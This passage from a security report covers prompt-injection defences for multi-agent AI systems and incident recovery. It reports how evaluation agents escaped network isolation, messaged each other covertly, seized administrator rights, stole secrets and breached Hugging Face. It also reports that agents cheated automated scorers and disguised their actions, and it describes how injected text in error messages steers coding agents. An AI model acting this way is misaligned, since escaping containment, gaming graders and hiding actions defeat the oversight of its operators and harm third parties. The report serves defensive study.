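| Progent | 7% / 1.7% | 25% / 1.6% | 13% / 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| DRIFT | 30% / 0.8% | 37% / 1.1% | 33% / 3.1% |

CaMeL's attack success rates of zero don't show that it is secure here, because the agent completed no work that an attacker could have disrupted. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to CaMeL's fixed program. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs detailed policies for each setting.

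Progent can revise its policy, but its policy model made errors when choosing permissions for so many tools. These errors built up until, late in a task, Progent was blocking almost every useful tool. Such errors are more likely to block longer tasks. If a policy permitted each necessary call 90% of the time, independently, it would permit every call in a three-call task 73% of the time, but in a seven-call task only 48% of the time.

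DRIFT kept the most utility of the three because it can approve some departures from its plan, but it still lost about a third or more of the tasks. Li and two co-authors also developed DRIFT, though its results on their benchmark are unflattering.

This table covers AgentDojo's standard attacks. Ma and colleagues later ran their adaptive attacks on the same tasks. An agent using GPT-4o-mini and Progent solved 7% of tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed the user's task in 12.0% of cases and the attacker's goal in 12.7%. Evidently, a strict policy can block most legitimate work and still let attacks through.

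ROPE, which blocks a sensitive call if an important argument comes from untrusted content, did much better. With ROPE, a GPT-4o-mini agent solved 43% of tasks, compared with 47% without a defence, and 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of tasks solved fell further, from 37% to 25%. The result suggests that an external check doesn't have to prevent most open-ended work, but ROPE needs an independent test because several of AutoDojo's creators also designed it.

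Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation. Their results therefore don't show how much work a user could rescue by approving blocked actions, or how many approvals that would take.

### Shells, live services and fleets

Most of these tests give the agent a fixed list of tools, but coding agents work through a command shell. *INFUSE* (2026) describes an October test of Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL on shell agents with five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, the attack success rates with and without the defence had overlapping 95% intervals. With 200 cases per comparison, the test could have missed a small benefit, but not a drop in attack success as large as Progent's on AgentDojo. *INFUSE* makes clear that the result applies only to these adaptations, but it shows that a defence built for named tools may not work as well on shell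 commands.

An attack's success also depends on where the agent encounters it. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who controls a service that someone else's coding agent has to use, and who puts instructions in the service's error messages. With GPT-5.4-mini, the same text succeeded in 9% of trials when it was in a file, 36% when it was in a log and 93% when it was returned in response to the agent's own action. A benchmark that plants text only in documents could therefore underestimate the risk.

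The attack also worked on commercial coding agents, in 61% of trials on Codex and 59% on Claude Code. The only defences Fu and colleagues tested were warnings and rules in the prompt. General warnings did little, while explicit rules stopped many attacks but led the agents to refuse legitimate work. The researchers recommend checking sensitive actions when the agent tries to carry them out, but they did not test this.

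There is also little evidence on the strongest models. Ma and colleagues tested one model they class as frontier, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but only with PIGuard or with no defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on newer models and groups of agents, but used AgentDojo's fixed injections. A stronger model may resist more attacks and write better policies, but it may also find more ways to carry out a harmful instruction with the tools it is allowed to use.

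None of these adaptive tests covers a fleet with shared memory, or combines tool rules, memory checks and typed messages. Their tasks also end after a few steps, so an attacker can't plant a note and wait. A realistic test in the three-agent company would let an attacker send emails for weeks, learn which ones the agents acted on and change the next email accordingly. It would measure how often the cloud-administration agent deleted the wrong storage and how many genuine cleanups the controls blocked.

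## What external checkpoints miss, and recovery after a failure

Even a control that passed such a test would check only the actions that reach it, and only against the rules it was given. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got past their network controls through a service those controls relied on, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

### A channel outside the checkpoint

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent ran in its own container without direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, an internal package service that supplied copies from public registries. Many containers shared one Artifactory credential.

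OpenAI relied on containers to keep the agents apart from each other and from the internet. But all the agents could reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could reach the internet. In May, during training runs, agents had already begun leaving notes for each other in Artifactory. They used the credential OpenAI had given them and didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the July episode for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory has no explicit barrier between its users. Any rule that let the agents install packages also let them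 post messages to each other.

Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer even though no outsider had planted instructions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity, so the counts are approximate.

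The incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, and that sentence was the only barrier. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, both of which assumed that a network block was in place.

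The earliest of these incidents dates from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed them too. With six such runs in 141,006, someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Trying to open an outside connection from each machine before the test would have been much quicker than reading transcripts. Anthropic says that checking all access paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

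A channel can also run through a supplier's systems. Matsuoka describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which hidden text in an email led ChatGPT's research agent to send inbox data to an attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored only its own computers and network could have missed the transfer. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

### Harm within granted permissions

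A checkpoint can also inspect an action, apply the right limits and still allow harm. OpenAI's guide for security teams gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds a subscription to a document-signing service about to lapse and renews it so that work can continue. The vendor and amount are within the agent's limits, but the company now has a contract that nobody authorised. The guide recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments while letting routine invoices go through automatically.

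Favouritism is harder to stop because no single action breaks a rule, as with the hotel booking that Progent would allow. If a planted note praises one of three approved storage suppliers, the cloud-administration agent may choose that supplier every time, and every purchase would pass the checks. Matsuoka cites the MemMorph experiment, in which three planted memory records biased an agent's choice of tools, with success rates of up to 85.9%.

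The company can detect this only by examining many purchases together. If the three suppliers were equally good and the agent chose at random, it would pick the favoured one ten times in a row with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. But an uncompromised agent would produce the same streak if that supplier charged less, so the streak is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. The company could remove the agent's discretion by having a person choose the supplier once a year or ordinary software compare the prices.

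### Wrong policies and careless approvals

Suppose the company lets the cloud-administration agent delete any storage volume labeled "test", and an engineer has mistakenly put that label on a volume of customer data. The checkpoint will follow the rule and let the agent delete the data. Tests that try to bypass the checkpoint wouldn't expose this error. Before turning the rule on, the company could list every volume the agent could delete and ask each volume's owner to check the list.

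When a rule requires a person's approval, that person becomes part of the checkpoint. Progent's attack success rate of zero, for example, depended on the assumption that the approver always spotted a dangerous request. Real approvers get little practice at spotting them. A fleet that generated 60 approval requests a day would generate 15,000 in a year of 250 working days. If three of those were malicious, an employee who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.98% of the time, and nothing in their daily experience would show them that this was a bad habit.

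Fewer requests and a better approval screen both help. OpenAI's guide says reviewers need to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A useful request would show that the agent's action would permanently delete volume 7, that someone changed a file there yesterday, and that the reason for deleting it came from an outside email.

People can also misjudge a warning. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

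OpenAI doesn't explain the advice in its report. One possible reason is that hacking looks normal during a hacking test. The company has since changed the default for the most serious alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible change because the run no longer continues by default when staff remain unsure.

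### Text that a person acts on

An agent that can't perform an action may still persuade someone else to do it. Suppose the company's cloud account prevents the cloud-administration agent from deleting backups. The agent has loaded the stranger's false note, so its weekly report recommends deleting the old backups of volume 7 to save money and includes the command to do it. An engineer runs the command with an administrator's login, and the backups are deleted even though every checkpoint on the agent worked.

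The engineer has become the confused deputy. Showing where each claim in the report came from would help, as would requiring two people to approve deleting any backup, whoever asks for it. A strict format for the report would not be enough, because a field can fit the format and still be false.

The same problem affects agents that only draft text. If a planted email leads the reader agent to put the wrong bank account number in a reply to a customer, the employee who approves the draft will see a polite, well-written message and probably miss the error. Ordinary software can compare the account number with the company's records before anyone sends the reply.

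### When the checkpoint itself is compromised

A checkpoint usually has more authority than the programs it checks, so an attacker can gain more by taking it over than by bypassing it. Artifactory was partly a security control, since it meant the containers didn't have to contact public registries directly. On 26 June, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights over it. In July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, agents used other flaws in it to reach the internet.

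On 19 July, agents went further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. They read 956 secrets from the company's credential store, including some for its security-monitoring tool. They also created network components that may have exposed a few internal systems to the internet. By then the agents could change parts of the boundary meant to contain them.

OpenAI concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. It is adding separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and around the wider cluster, along with controls that stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. A simpler checkpoint would also help, since a package server has many functions that a checkpoint doesn't need, and any of them may contain a flaw.

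### Complete mediation in a large fleet

Critics can fairly object that complete mediation is unattainable in a large fleet. Any place where one agent writes and another reads is a channel, and a growing company adds such places all the time. OpenAI's report acknowledges that gaps often come from human error, or from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. If a fleet had 500 paths and its operators had closed each one correctly with an independent probability of 99.5%, the chance that all 500 were closed would be

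0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 8%.

A partial boundary still limits the damage if the most consequential actions pass through it. The three-agent company may never find every channel between its agents, but it can list the actions that would hurt it most: deleting backups, paying money, creating credentials and publishing software. If these pass through five checkpoints, and each independently has a 99.5% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.995⁵, or about 97.5%. If they all hold, a false note could still spread to every agent, but it couldn't lead one to delete the backups.

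The Hugging Face incident only partly supports this reply. One agent obtained a credential for a single production machine and could read information about that machine. Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for secrets from the wider cluster, but other agents reached such secrets by another route. The boundary limited what one agent could do with one credential but didn't protect the secrets from the group as a whole.

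The company therefore still needs complete mediation for the few actions it cares about most. This is realistic for deletions and payments, which a cloud provider or bank can block at the account. It is much harder for secrets, because an agent that has read one can send it out through any open channel.

### Why replacing the model is not enough

When a checkpoint fails, replacing the agent that misbehaved may not remove the cause. Suppose that on Monday a stranger's email leads the reader agent to save a note saying that volumes 7 and 8 are obsolete. On Thursday, the cloud-administration agent loads the note and deletes volume 7 before an engineer stops it. On Friday, the company reinstalls the model from a signed release. The new files have the same hash as the old ones because nobody had altered the model.

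The next cleanup is on Monday. The harness loads the same note into the fresh model's prompt, and the agent deletes volume 8.

Other incomplete repairs fail in similar ways:

| What the company does | Where the false claim survives |
|---|---|
| Replaces the model | The shared note |
| Replaces the model and deletes the note | A weekly summary that repeats the note |
| Restores shared memory from Tuesday's backup | The backup, which includes Monday's note |
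| Clears shared memory but leaves messages on | The reader agent's private notes, which it sends to the others |

Matsuoka therefore advises responders to find and reset every place that can hold lasting state, including memory, skills, start-up files and stored experience. Responders also need to know when the first bad entry appeared, because any later backup may contain it. At OpenAI, agents posted the first message on Artifactory on 12 May, and staff discovered the administrator-level compromise 54 days later, on 5 July. With only 30 days of backups, a company in that position would have no copy from before the problem began.

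### The order of recovery

The company should first stop agents from messaging each other and stop any process that synchronises their notes or settings. Otherwise an infected agent can pass the false claim to one that staff have just cleaned. The company should also make shared memory read-only and stop running agents that might act on the note. When OpenAI began its containment on 20 July, it disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

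Next, the company revokes the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI's guide, stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A stopped agent may leave a valid token at another service, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way. Responders should also replace any key that can create new credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but an attacker who still has the key can create more.

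Before wiping any machine, staff need to preserve the evidence. Matsuoka recommends keeping prompts, proposed actions, checkpoint decisions, network destinations and results in append-only storage that the model can't reach. This prevents an agent from changing an entry later, but the entry may have been misleading from the start. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of what they did, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if those logs were unaltered but contained entries that were misleading when written. The two reports don't establish whether this happened.

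A second record, kept by the system that received the action, helps expose such entries. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Its investigators matched the agents' logs from a code sandbox with logs from Hugging Face's own platform.

Hugging Face needed an AI model to analyse that many records, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company instead used an open-weight model on its own infrastructure, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The disclosure advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

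Once the evidence is safe, the company can rebuild the agents from signed configuration, including their prompts, skills, tool definitions and policies. Restoring last week's configuration unchanged would also restore the weakness that let the attack succeed, so the company needs to correct the faulty rule and sign a new release.

OpenAI's first recovery was too narrow because it closed the way the agents had broken in but left them able to communicate. On 5 and 6 July, the company rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the known flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board in the rebuilt service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't known about the earlier board or understood why communication between agents mattered.

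The company restores the shared memory next. Suppose it holds 400 notes, of which 300 trace back entirely to the company's own systems, 60 draw on outside email and 40 have no recorded origin. The company can load the 300 into a new store and quarantine the other 100 until someone checks them. It should discard the old summaries and write new ones from the approved notes, since an old summary may repeat a claim whose source is now in quarantine.

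Finally, the company reconnects the agents in stages. The reader agent can return first, with private memory and no way to message the others. The coding agent might follow, then the cloud-administration agent with permission only to list servers. Permission to delete storage should return last. OpenAI likewise restores its models one workload at a time, with limited network access and extra monitoring.

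A first day without incidents doesn't show that the new store is clean. If one poisoned note remained and each session had an independent 5% chance of loading it, there would be a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the first ten sessions loaded it. It would take 59 sessions to bring that chance below 5%. Staff can test much faster by turning off deletion, asking the agents directly about the storage volumes, and checking which notes the harness retrieves.

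### Protected backups

None of these steps brings back volume 7 unless a usable copy exists. Matsuoka recommends protecting backups with separate credentials and keeping versions that nobody can alter. These measures protect against different failures, so a company needs both. In the table, versions stay locked for a fixed period that no administrator can shorten.

| What happens | Separate credential only | Unalterable versions only |
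|---|---|---|
| The cloud-administration agent tries to delete the backups | Blocked | Blocked while the versions are locked |
| The agent tries to turn off future backups | Blocked | New backups stop |
| An attacker steals the backup administrator's login | Old backups can be deleted | Old backups survive while locked |
| The nightly job copies damaged data | It may overwrite the only good copy | Earlier versions survive |

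Matsuoka describes an attack that shows why the credential matters. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through npm packages in November 2025, carried code to destroy every file in the user's home directory that the user's account could change. The code ran only if the worm failed to spread and steal data. It would have destroyed any backup kept in that directory under the same account, along with the originals.

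The lock has to last longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. With a 30-day lock, an attacker who stole the backup administrator's login and waited could delete each version as its lock expired. Longer locks use more storage. They also preserve any poisoned notes in the backup, so the company still has to check the origin of every note it restores.
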